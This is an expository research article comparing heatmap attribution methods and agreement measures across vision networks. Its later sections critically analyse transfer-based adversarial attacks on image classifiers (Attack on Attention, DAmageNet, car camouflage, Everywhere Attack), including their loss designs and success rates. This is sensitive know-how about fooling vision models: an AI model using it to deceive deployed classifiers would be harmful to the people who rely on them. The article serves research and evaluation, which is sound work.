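# Do vision models look at the same places? Comparing saliency and attention maps across tasks and architectures

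## What a heatmap measures and how two are compared

In computer vision, a heatmap is a grid of scores showing how much each pixel or small patch of an image matters to a model's output. Most of these models are neural networks that classify images. They take in pixel values and return a score for each class, such as "boxer" or "tiger cat". A heatmap traces one of these class scores back to the pixels. Developers use heatmaps to find out why a network made a mistake, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers use them to guess which parts of a photograph an unfamiliar network depends on, which works only if a heatmap from one network also applies to another.

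In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) drew heatmaps of a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat for VGG and ResNet, two widely used designs of convolutional network (a network that passes small filters across the image, layer after layer). If both networks name the dog, do they use the same pixels? Would a network that estimates each point's distance from the camera use those pixels too?

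It is harder to make a heatmap for the depth network because it outputs a whole picture of distances and has no "dog" score to trace back. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, looked for the smallest set of pixels from which the network could still produce nearly the same depth picture. Song, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps*, computed a map for every unit in a network's internal summary of the image and averaged the maps. These methods define importance differently, so a comparison across tasks depends on which definition the researcher picked.

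### What can differ between two maps

Two heatmaps can differ in the image, the task, or the class within a task. For example, the same network gives different maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat". The networks can differ in architecture, training objective, training data, and seed, which is the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The method used to draw the map can also differ. If a study compares a ResNet's map made with one method to a transformer's map made with another, both architecture and method have changed, so the comparison cannot show which one caused a disagreement.

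The choice of method alone can change a heatmap considerably. Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, trained three convolutional classifiers to detect breast-cancer metastases in microscope images and made heatmaps for each with eight methods. They then measured how much these maps overlapped with maps from ProtoPNet, a network that classifies by comparing patches with learned prototypes and so produces its own heatmap. Occlusion and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) overlapped most with the ProtoPNet maps, and Deconvolution and LIME least. Since the classifiers stayed the same while the methods changed, the spread is good evidence that the method matters. It is weaker evidence about which method is right, because Amorim and colleagues trained the ProtoPNets separately, and a ProtoPNet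 and an ordinary classifier may not use the same tissue.

### Seven kinds of map

Write x for the image, xᵢ for the value of one pixel, and S(x) for the score of the chosen class.

The **input gradient** goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. The map is therefore

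Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|,

with the largest value over the three colour channels where the image has colour. A high value marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues called the result a saliency map. Researchers on human vision use the same term for a prediction of where people will look.

**Gradient times input** keeps the sign and multiplies by the pixel itself:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ.

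Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference between the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input with two investments whose total value in ten years is 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, 10 against 1.05. But if someone puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the products are 1,050 and 100. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, while the product approximates each investment's contribution to the current total.

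**Occlusion** measures such a contribution directly. One covers a patch, runs the network again and records the drop:

Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with patch i covered).

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the test for image classifiers, using a grey square that moves across the photograph. The test requires no access to the network's structure, weights or gradients, as *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out. It is slow, and some versions can take hours for a single image. The size of the square also affects the map. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map concentrates on the main subject only when the square is large.

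These methods can disagree even on a simple function without any of them being wrong. Take S = min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. A small change in x₁ changes the score, but a small change in x₂ does not, so the gradient and gradient times input both give (1, 0). Setting either input to zero lowers the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives (1, 1). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also describes a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the score is 1.

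**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) hands the score backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give the output unit a relevance equal to the score and require that the total stay the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. A unit k with relevance Rₖ passes to each unit i that feeds it a share in proportion to what i contributed:

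Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where a stands for a unit's activation and w for the weight of a connection. If a unit with relevance 9 received 2 from one source and 1 from another, it passes back 6 and 3. Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, so the name does not settle which map one gets.

**Grad-CAM** reads a late convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, A¹, A², and so on. Each feature map k gets a weight, the average over its Z cells of the gradient of the class score:

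αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only evidence for the class remains. For VGG the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which software then stretches to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps were very similar to occlusion maps but took a fraction of the computation, and that maps from shallower layers separated classes less well. The formula varies between papers. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* discards negative weights before the sum, while Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative totals after it.

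The remaining two kinds belong to vision transformers. A transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a vector, a token. Many add a class token, from which the final layer reads the answer. In every layer each token draws on the others, and the **attention weights** are the proportions in which it does so. For the class token, with a query vector q, and patches with key vectors kᵢ of length d,

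αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d).

A transformer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, one in each attention "head", and a common heatmap averages them. An attention weight determines how much of a patch's content is used, but that content may be irrelevant to the class. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses Grad-ECLIP, which accounts for this by multiplying the patch's attention weight αᵢ by the product of its content vector and a gradient. A patch with a large weight but useless content then scores near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier raised a related objection for an older kind of language network, in which a word can influence the output by routes other than attention, which an attention map leaves out.

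**Token decoding** applies a network's last step to tokens that step does not normally process. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, define it for two cases. In a classifier, one runs the classification head, normally applied to the class token, on each patch token and takes the score for "boxer" as that patch's score. In CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space, one projects each patch token into that space and takes its cosine similarity with the caption "a photo of a boxer". Most such classifiers train the head on the class token alone, so token decoding assumes that patch tokens encode information in the same way as the class token, which the paper tests.

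### The function and the way of computing it

A network's input-output function maps each image to its scores, and many different networks can compute the same function. The input gradient, gradient times input and occlusion depend only on this function, so two networks that return the same scores for every image have the same maps by these methods. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. Gradients have it because, by the chain rule, differentiating through an intermediate step gives the same derivative as differentiating the output directly with respect to the input.

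LRP, Grad-CAM, attention weights and token decoding all read quantities inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of tiny networks that makes the consequence easy to check by hand:

Network A: ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

Network B: ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

They agree on every input. For example, both return 1 at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1. They differ only in where the constant −1 (a bias) enters.

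| Scores of (x₁, x₂) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Occlusion with zero | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| LRP, bias left out of the shares | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, bias counted in the shares | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The two LRP rows explain an apparent contradiction in the literature. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP violates implementation invariance. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common variant, ε-LRP, equals gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) derives a similar result for piecewise linear networks if the calculation includes the bias terms. Both claims hold, depending on how the bias is treated. When it is included, LRP in these networks depends only on the function the network computes, but its scores here add up to 2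 although the output is 1. When it is left out, the scores add up to the output, as Bach and colleagues wanted, but they depend on how the network is wired. Vision transformers use other nonlinearities, so the equivalence doesn't cover them.

*Explaining Explanations* (2020) argues that without invariance a map may encode unimportant features of a model's structure instead of its decision surface. That is a good objection if the question is what the network responds to. If the question is how the network computes its answer, a map should be sensitive to internals, though they should be learned ones, which one can test by replacing the trained weights with random ones. When two networks have different input gradients on an image, their functions differ there, but networks with different Grad-CAM maps might still compute the same function. Schaffer and colleagues prove for a toy transformer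 that identical outputs are compatible with opposite token-decoding maps. VGG and ResNet also have different last layers, so "the last layer's map" means something slightly different in each.

### Measures of agreement

Let A and B now be two maps on the same grid, each a list of n scores.

*Cosine similarity* is A·B / (‖A‖‖B‖), the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 when one map is a positive multiple of the other. Song and colleagues used it to compare networks trained for different tasks.

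*Spearman correlation* replaces the scores in each map with their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the scores.

*Structural similarity*, which engineers devised for judging compressed pictures, compares the maps window by window. With means μ, variances σ², covariance σ_AB and two small constants c₁ and c₂, the value in a window is

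(2μ_Aμ_B + c₁)(2σ_AB + c₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + c₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + c₂)),

and the final figure is the average over windows. A window where both maps are blank scores exactly 1, so two maps with a lot of empty background can score well on the background.

*IoU (intersection over union) of the top 20%* takes the highest-scoring fifth of each map and divides the area they share by the area that at least one of them covers.

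*Coverage* is the share of one map's highlighted area that the other map also highlights. It comes from research on adversarial examples, images that somebody has changed slightly so that a model errs, and its usual form needs that field's vocabulary. An attacker who cannot inspect the target makes the adversarial example on a model to hand, the surrogate, and tries it on an unseen one, the victim. The example transfers if it fools the victim too, and the transfer rate is the share that do. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attack wants a particular one. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, define coverage as

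C = |V ∩ S| / |V|,

where V and S are the areas that the victim's and the surrogate's maps highlight. They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and count as highlighted whatever exceeds two thirds.

Transfer rates also need a baseline. Zhang and colleagues count a transfer whenever the victim model's answer to the changed image is wrong. An image the model would have got wrong anyway therefore counts as a success, unless the experimenters drop such images beforehand.

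Here are two maps on a grid of 25 patches, say from two classifiers that both name the dog:

```
Map A            Map B
1 1 1 1 1        1 1 1 1 1
1 3 3 3 1        1 1 3 1 1
1 1 3 3 1        1 1 3 3 1
1 1 1 1 1        1 1 3 3 1
1 1 1 1 1        1 1 1 1 1
```

Each map has five high patches, which are its top 20%, and the two maps share three of them. Seven patches are high in at least one map, so the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43. Coverage is 3/5, or 0.60, in either direction. For the cosine, the products sum to 3·9 + 4·3 + 18·1 = 57 and each map's squared length is 5·9 + 20·1 = 65, so the result is 57/65, or 0.88. The Spearman correlation is 0.50 when tied patches share their average rank.

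The same pair of maps therefore scores 0.43, 0.50, 0.60 or 0.88, depending on the measure. The measures also respond differently to changes in the maps. Replacing every 1 with a 0 lowers the cosine from 0.88 to 0.60 and leaves the other three unchanged. Adding random noise to the 1s, too faint to see, barely changes cosine, IoU and coverage, but it lowers the Spearman correlation to about 0.24 on average, because the ranking now includes twenty patches in meaningless order. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) showed a similar problem in research on human gaze. It took six gaze models and derived each model's best map for each of seven measures. Maps from different models for the same measure looked more alike than maps from one model for different measures.

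### What chance gives

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the value that two unrelated maps would reach. If the top 20% of patches in each map are independent, a given patch is in both sets with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and in at least one with probability 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36. The chance level for their IoU is therefore 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11. On a grid of only 25 patches, the exact average is 0.12. An IoU of 0.43 is well above that, though on a grid this small two random maps still reach at least 0.43 about one time in 26.

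For Spearman correlation the chance level is zero. Cosine similarity also has a chance level of zero when scores are as often negative as positive, but many heatmaps contain no negative scores, and then the level is much higher. Take two unrelated maps whose scores are absolute values of standard Gaussian numbers, a rough model of an input gradient. The average of such a score is √(2/π), so the average product of two independent ones is 2/π. The average square is 1. On a large map the cosine is therefore close to

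(2/π) / (√1 · √1) = 2/π ≈ 0.64.

A cosine of 0.64 between two networks' maps may look like substantial agreement when there could be none. The chance level also depends on how flat the maps are. In the 25-patch example, shuffling one map gives an average cosine of 0.75, which makes the original 0.88 less impressive. The chance level rises to about 0.95 if each map is itself the mean of ten independent Gaussian maps of this kind. This matters for any comparison that averages absolute gradients over many units, although real units are not independent and the exact figure will differ.

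Coverage has no fixed chance level. If the surrogate's map highlights a given share of the image at random, it covers that same share of the victim's area on average. In the example, a surrogate map that highlights five of the 25 patches at random scores 0.20 on average, one that highlights ten scores 0.40, and one that highlights everything always scores 1. Zeng and colleagues set their threshold two thirds of the way up the scale, so the highlighted area varies from image to image. A map with a single sharp peak keeps fewer pixels than a broad one. Coverage can therefore rise either because the two maps agree more or because the surrogate's map highlights a larger area.

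All of these chance levels assume that a heatmap's high scores could fall anywhere, but in photographs they mostly fall near the middle, because people put the subject there. Suppose the top five patches of both maps always lie in the central block of nine and are otherwise unrelated. The expected overlap then gives an IoU of about 0.38, more than three times the ordinary chance level. Both maps in the example above do lie in that block. Two random maps confined to it would match or beat their IoU of 0.43 nearly two times in three, so centring alone would usually produce the agreement that looked clear.

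Gaze research has already dealt with this. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) includes a "center prior" among its baselines, a smooth blob in the middle of the frame that doesn't depend on the image's content. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014) argues that anyone interested in what the image itself contributes should use this center bias as the zero point instead of a uniform map. The argument applies to networks with little change.

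Coarse maps raise agreement for a different reason. A Grad-CAM map of VGG has 196 cells, which software enlarges to cover the roughly 50,000 pixels of a standard input image, so each cell covers about 16 × 16 pixels. If one network relies on the dog's eye and another on the fur beside it, and both fall in the same cell, the coarse maps can be identical even though pixel-level maps would not overlap. Enlarging the map also makes neighbouring pixels nearly identical, so almost any result will look significant in a statistical test that treats the pixels as independent observations. A better baseline pairs one network's map of the dog with the other network's map of an unrelated photograph, made by the same method on the same grid, and repeats this over many photographs. Centring and coarseness affect these mismatched pairs as much as the matched ones, so only the additional agreement in the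 matched pairs is agreement about the dog.

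## Image classifiers: an attack that relies on shared heatmaps

Shared heatmaps should be easiest to find among ordinary image classifiers. Networks such as VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 differ in design, but all learned to sort the same ImageNet photographs into the same 1,000 classes. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) assumed that such networks have similar heatmaps and built an attack, called Attack on Attention, on that assumption. If the assumption holds, disrupting the heatmap of a surrogate should also disrupt the heatmaps of victims with other architectures, causing them to misclassify the image too. The attack does transfer better than the two standard attacks used as baselines, but it is less clear that shared heatmaps are the reason.

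### Losses built from a heatmap

An attack of this kind changes an image in small steps that each lower a number called the loss. In projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, lowering the loss makes the correct class less probable. Chen and colleagues kept the small steps but replaced the loss with quantities computed from the surrogate's heatmap. The heatmap, which they call "attention", is an attribution map computed with a variant of LRP that separates the chosen class more clearly from the others.

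Let T be the total heat in the map for the correct class, meaning the sum of the absolute scores of all pixels, and let U be the same total for the class that the network ranks second. The *suppress loss* is T, so lowering it fades the map. The *boundary loss* is T − U, which falls when the correct class loses heat or the second-ranked class gains some. The *logarithmic boundary loss* is log T − log U, so it depends on the ratio of the totals instead of their difference. The *distract loss* scales the map to a peak of 1, so that only its shape matters, and falls as the map becomes less like the one for the original photograph. This pushes heat into places that mattered little before. The combined loss adds PGD's loss to the logarithmic boundary loss.

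To compare these losses, Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples on ResNet50 from five random draws of 200 ImageNet photographs, leaving out those that the victim already got wrong. Every attack had the same limit on how much it could change a photograph. All the attacks fooled ResNet50 itself nearly every time, but their transfer rates to seven other networks differed considerably. The table gives the transfer rates for DenseNet121, for NASNetLarge (a network whose layout was found by automated search) and on average.

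| Loss | What it measures | DenseNet121 | NASNetLarge | Mean of seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | probability of the correct class | 67.8% | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| Suppress | T | 66.8% | 33.0% | 48.3% |
| Distract | shape of the map | 67.1% | 31.0% | 48.2% |
| Boundary | T − U | 50.2% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Logarithmic boundary | log T − log U | 74.9% | 36.3% | 54.1% |
| Combined | logarithmic boundary and PGD | 78.7% | 41.0% | 57.4% |

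The combined loss beats PGD on all seven networks, by 11 to 17 points.

Chen and colleagues then ran a strengthened version of the attack on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, this time with VGG19 as the surrogate, and published the altered images as a dataset called DAmageNet. They tested 13 networks that had no defence against attacks, and each one misclassified more than 85% of the images. (A thesis from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *Semantic-Based Adversarial Attack and Its Transferability* (2020), extends the attack to networks that locate objects.)

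The 85% needs two corrections. One of the 13 networks is VGG19 itself, with an error rate of 99.99%, and another is its close relative VGG16, with 99.85%. Ordinary mistakes also count towards the total: ResNet152, for example, gets 86.8% of DAmageNet wrong, but it gets 28.7% of the original photographs wrong too. Suppose that all of those earlier errors are still errors. The attack then spoiled

(86.8 − 28.7) / (100 − 28.7) ≈ 81%

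of the answers that had been right. The true share is higher if some of the earlier errors turned into correct answers by luck. ResNet152 has the lowest corrected figure of the 13, so the transfer is large by any reasonable count.

### Does the transfer come from shared heatmaps?

The direct evidence that the heatmaps are similar is visual. One figure shows maps of three photographs for VGG19, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, which Chen and colleagues judge to be similar. The rest of the paper reports error rates and the sizes of the changes to the images. It does not measure agreement between maps, by overlap, correlation or any other method, so there is no score to compare with chance. The maps in the figure could look alike simply because they all highlight the centre of the image.

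Another figure gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. Chen and colleagues attacked one photograph using the distract loss on ResNet50, then drew the heatmaps of several networks. The heat had moved away from the object in ResNet50's map and, they report, in the others too. But they also mention that earlier researchers had treated a changed heatmap as a sign that an attack had worked, although none of those attacks included the heatmap in its loss. If a network no longer recognises a salamander, its map for "salamander" will probably change whatever caused the error. The changes in the other networks' maps may therefore be a result of the misclassification rather than its cause.

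The transfer rates are better evidence, and those for the boundary loss fit the theory poorly. This loss uses the same kind of heatmap as the others, yet it transfers worse than PGD to all seven networks. On a few of them the gap is no larger than the variation between the five draws, but on DenseNet121 it is nearly 18 points. Chen and colleagues modelled the boundary loss on CW, their other standard attack, which compares the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class. CW averages 44.5% over the seven networks. Replacing the scores with heatmap totals lowered the average to 37.8%, so attacking the heatmap isn't enough by itself.

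Taking logarithms then raised the average from 37.8% to 54.1%. The two losses use the same pair of maps, so the extra 16 points can't come from better agreement between the networks' maps. Suppose the correct class's total heat, T, is 100 and its rival's, U, is 5. For the boundary loss, removing one unit of heat from the correct class counts as much as adding one to the rival. For the logarithmic loss, adding a unit to the rival counts about twenty times as much as removing one from the correct class, because one unit is a fifth of the rival's total and only a hundredth of the correct class's. The attack now works mostly by building up a wrong class. Chen and colleagues had a sensible reason for introducing the logarithm, but it concerned only scale: the size of heatmap values varies a lot between models.

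People call two heatmaps similar when the heat is in the same places, but T and U also ignore location, because they are sums over the whole image. If all the heat moved from the dog to the grass, T would stay the same. Three of the four heatmap losses, including the most successful one, therefore ignore where the heat lies, though the changes they make to the image may still gather there. Only the distract loss compares positions, and it does about as well as the suppress loss, four points above PGD on average but slightly below PGD on DenseNet121. Because plain LRP preserves the total, T equals the class score when no pixel's score is negative, so fading the map is an indirect way of lowering the score, as ordinary attacks do. Chen and colleagues use a variant that departs from plain LRP, so their losses are not identical to a loss on the score, but they may be closer to one than the word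 "attention" suggests.

Transfer also depends on direction. PGD examples made on VGG19 fooled InceptionV3 71.8% of the time, but examples made on InceptionV3 fooled VGG19 only 40.7% of the time. The IoU, cosine or Spearman correlation of two maps is the same whichever network comes first, so these measures cannot explain the gap. Chen and colleagues suggest that VGG19 is a good surrogate because its heatmaps are much clearer. That may be right, but it would explain the gap by a property of VGG19's maps rather than by what the two networks share. Coverage does depend on direction, so it might match the gap if measured.

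Some of the paper's results allow a rough test of the theory. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 observation by Dong and colleagues that different models rely on different regions of an image, especially if they are adversarially trained (trained on adversarial examples as a defence). If shared heatmaps gave the combined loss its advantage over PGD, that advantage should shrink against adversarially trained models. With ResNet50 as the surrogate and the same strengthening added to both attacks, the combined loss gains 13 points on ordinary InceptionV3 and 22 points on an adversarially trained InceptionV3. On InceptionResNetV2 it gains 16 points on the ordinary network and 18 on the adversarially trained one. The gain is only half a point on a third adversarially trained network, a ResNeXt101 with extra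 layers that remove noise. This fits the prediction, but that network resists nearly everything, with an error rate of 35.4% on DAmageNet against 32.2% on the original photographs. The test is indirect because Chen and colleagues did not measure these networks' heatmaps, but two of the three comparisons contradict the theory's prediction.

### Gradients as a rival explanation

Changing an attack's loss changes the gradients it follows, and some gradients transfer to other networks better than others, whether or not a heatmap is involved. For example, Chen and colleagues strengthened their attack for DAmageNet by averaging the gradient at each step over several darker copies of the image, which keeps the attack from relying too closely on quirks of the surrogate. With this change and no heatmap, PGD averages 58.0% over the seven networks, about the same as the combined loss without the change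 (57.0% in that set of runs). *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* improves transfer by changing how the gradient passes back through the surrogate, and suggests that attacks on a network's internal features could be reinterpreted in similar terms.

When Chen and colleagues applied the averaging to the combined loss, however, the mean transfer rate rose to 71.8%, 14 points above PGD with the same averaging. The heatmap loss therefore improves transfer beyond what averaging achieves alone. It could do so by targeting regions that the networks share, by targeting features they share regardless of region (such as fur texture), or just by smoothing the gradient.

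Two experiments could separate these explanations. The first would measure, for each photograph and each pair of surrogate and victim, how well the two networks' heatmaps of the unaltered photograph agree, relative to heatmaps of mismatched photographs. If shared heatmaps are the reason, the combined loss should beat PGD by the widest margin on photographs where the maps agree. The comparison would have to be between photographs that the victim classifies with similar confidence, since a network that barely recognises the dog may produce an odd heatmap and also be easy for any attack to fool.

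The second experiment would keep the gradient calculation but remove the information about the object's location. The distract loss normally drives the surrogate's map away from the map of the original photograph. The experiment would use the map of an unrelated photograph as the reference instead, and the calculation would still go through the same layers in the same way. If the examples transferred just as well, the position of the heat would have little to do with their transfer. If transfer fell back to the level of PGD, the theory of shared heatmaps would have its first good support. A shuffled map wouldn't work as a control for the other three losses, because they use the map's total, which stays the same when its pixels are rearranged.

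### Camouflage for a car

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, base the same assumption on an analogy with the brain. Different people's brains show similar activity in response to the same stimulus, so they reason that artificial networks, which they regard as derived from the human nervous system, may have similar attention patterns for the same object. The analogy is loose, but they also drew the heatmaps of Inception-V3, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet for a photograph of a panda and computed the structural similarity of each pair. They describe the values as comparatively high, but show them only as a coloured grid.

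A single panda image is limited evidence. Blank background may also have raised the structural similarity, and there is no mismatched pair for comparison. The paper's nearest equivalent is ResNet-152's map for a class it had not predicted, in which the heat moved off the panda and spread thinly over the image. The agreement Wang and colleagues found therefore concerns a class that is in the photograph, and it may not extend to absent classes, which matter for targeted attacks.

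Their attack paints a pattern on a car to break up the high-valued regions of a surrogate model's heatmap and lower their values. A second term in the loss keeps the pattern looking like an ordinary sticker. They designed it on ResNet-50 in a driving simulator and tested it on 3,000 rendered images. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 32.5%.

Part of that drop comes from putting any sticker on the car. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues switched off the heatmap term and optimised the pattern only to look natural. ResNet-152's accuracy still fell to 47.9%, a drop more than half as large as the full attack's, while VGG-19's rose from 40.6% on the plain car to 50.0%. The car with this harmless sticker is a fairer baseline than the plain car. Compared with that baseline, the finished camouflage lowers the accuracy of each of the four networks by between 15 and 20 points.

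The heatmap term may well help a little, but the new camouflage's lead over other methods is too small to show that shared heatmaps are what makes the attack transfer between networks. MeshAdv, an older method without a heatmap term, was also run on ResNet-50 and came within three points of the new camouflage on every network. Wang and colleagues then printed the patterns, stuck them on a toy car and took 144 photographs. Their method again came first on all four networks, but it beat the best rival by only two to five photographs.

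### Heatmap-based attacks in the 2026 benchmark

In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Samples via Attention*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2020) proposed steering an attack towards features that "are likely to be adopted by diverse architectures". Their attack adds a loss term that rewards a difference between the surrogate's Grad-CAM maps of the original and altered images. They reported that it outperformed the best methods of the time.

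Wu and colleagues' attack does much worse in a recent comparison. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran many published attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 images and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They averaged each attack's success rate over 13 models: the surrogate, three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. Wu and colleagues' attack averaged less than 30%, compared with 27.7% for a basic step-by-step attack and 38.3% for the same basic attack with momentum (each step keeps some of the direction of the previous ones). It fooled no model other than the surrogate more than 43% of the time.

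These averages make weak attacks look stronger than they are, because they include the surrogate, which almost every attack fools, and a defended model that is wrong about 40% of the time under even the weakest attacks, presumably because it misclassifies many unaltered images. The rerun may also have understated the strength of Wu and colleagues' method, as reimplementations sometimes do. Still, the benchmark's result for the attack that uses Grad-CAM gives little support to its general advice that attention maps can serve as objectives for better transfer. The benchmark's table of attacks with unusual loss functions does not include Attack on Attention, so it is unclear how the earlier 57% would compare with the benchmark's results.

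The best attacks in that table work on features inside the surrogate. They weight the feature maps of an intermediate layer by how much each feature matters, then try to weaken the important features. The older of these attacks get the weights from gradients. This is nearly the method of Grad-CAM, except that the attacks keep the features separate instead of adding them up into one map. The strongest attack averages about 71%. This result fits better with the idea that networks of different architectures share features than with the idea that they share heatmaps, although feature attacks and heatmap attacks also differ in other ways.

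Several successful attacks rest on the opposite assumption to Chen and colleagues', that different models have different heatmaps. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduced a method that cuts the image into blocks and shuffles and rotates them while computing the gradient. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues say the method is meant to make different models' heatmaps more consistent, which would be unnecessary if the maps already agreed. It averages 74.0%. Another method, which averages 74.4%, bends the image to imitate the different regions that different models rely on. The highest-scoring attack in the benchmark, at 91.2%, combines transformations of the image with random perturbations and has no heatmap in its loss. Attacks designed for networks with different heatmaps now transfer at least as well as any attack designed for networks with shared ones, so an attack's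 success is poor evidence for its designers' assumption about heatmaps.

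## Targeted attacks: where classifiers' heatmaps disagree

A targeted attack makes a model output a class the attacker chose, such as "marmoset" for a photograph with no marmoset in it. This is much harder than an untargeted attack, and Zeng and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the heatmaps. They argue that different networks' heatmaps tend to overlap for the class in the picture, as Chen and colleagues assumed, but differ widely for the attacker's target class. They measured only the differences for target classes. For the overlap, they cite Wu and colleagues, whose attack uses Grad-CAM maps.

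### Planting a marmoset

To illustrate the problem, Zeng and colleagues altered a photograph that includes a crown of flowers so that VGG16 classified it as a marmoset (a small monkey). They then drew Grad-CAM maps for that class on VGG16 and three victim models. VGG16's map highlights the lower part of the flower crown, as if the attack had put a marmoset there. The map for ResNet50, one of the victims, highlights the lower right of the image instead. The attack failed on all three victims.

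An attacker can't know in advance which region a victim model will use, so the Everywhere Attack adds features of the target class to many regions. It divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid and, at each step, picks nine of the sixteen blocks at random. For each one, it makes an extra image that shows only that block on a plain background. It then adjusts the photograph to push the surrogate's prediction towards "marmoset" on all nine extra images and on the whole photograph, so each block has to support that prediction on its own. In the example, VGG16's map now has several peaks, including one in the region that ResNet50 highlights and another in DenseNet121's region. Both of those networks now classify the photograph as "marmoset".

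The method does seem to plant several targets. When Zeng and colleagues started from a plain grey image and aimed for "chickadee", an ordinary attack produced a pattern with one large bird, while the Everywhere version produced at least four small ones.

The maps of networks that the attack did not fool are harder to interpret. Suppose ResNet50's raw map for "marmoset" peaks at 0.1, while its map for the real object peaks at 10. Rescaling turns both peaks into 1, so faint evidence for a marmoset looks as strong as the evidence for the real object. If two networks detect almost nothing that resembles a marmoset, chance may determine where each map peaks, and the maps would then disagree because of that lack of evidence.

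### How much of the rise in coverage is area?

Zeng and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of the victim's highlighted area that the surrogate's map highlights too. They used VGG16 as the surrogate and an ordinary attack that raises the target's probability, and averaged coverage over 200 images. The table also gives the targeted success rates for the same attack and networks, measured on the full set of 1,000 images.

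| Victim | Coverage, ordinary attack | Coverage, Everywhere | Success, ordinary attack | Success, Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.378 | 0.645 | 0.3% | 16.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.383 | 0.638 | 0.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.251 | 0.504 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the Everywhere Attack has essentially solved the mismatch. But coverage does not penalise a surrogate map for being large, and this attack is designed to give the surrogate's map more peaks.

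Suppose an image has 100 cells, and the victim's map highlights 25 of them. The surrogate's map highlights 20, of which 10 are in the victim's area, so coverage is 10/25, or 0.40. If the surrogate's map then highlights 32 of the remaining 80 cells (40%) at random, it will on average add 40% of the 15 victim cells it had missed, which is 6. Coverage rises to 16/25, or 0.64, nearly the same rise as for ResNet50. The IoU falls slightly, from 10/35 (0.29) to 16/61 (0.26), because most of the new cells are outside the victim's area.

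The same reasoning shows how much extra area the real maps would need. If coverage rose from C₁ to C₂ through blind spreading alone, the new peaks would have to fill a fraction

(C₂ − C₁) / (1 − C₁)

of the area that the surrogate's map had left out. That comes to 0.43 for ResNet50, 0.41 for DenseNet121 and 0.34 for Inception-v3. These are large fractions for maps that keep only scores above two thirds of their peak, so area alone probably doesn't explain the whole rise. It could explain more if the victims' maps and the new peaks both gather near the middle of the image, where less extra area would be enough. The calculation is rough, since it assumes that the victim's map stays the same and that the surrogate's old peaks survive. Zeng and colleagues do not report the areas.

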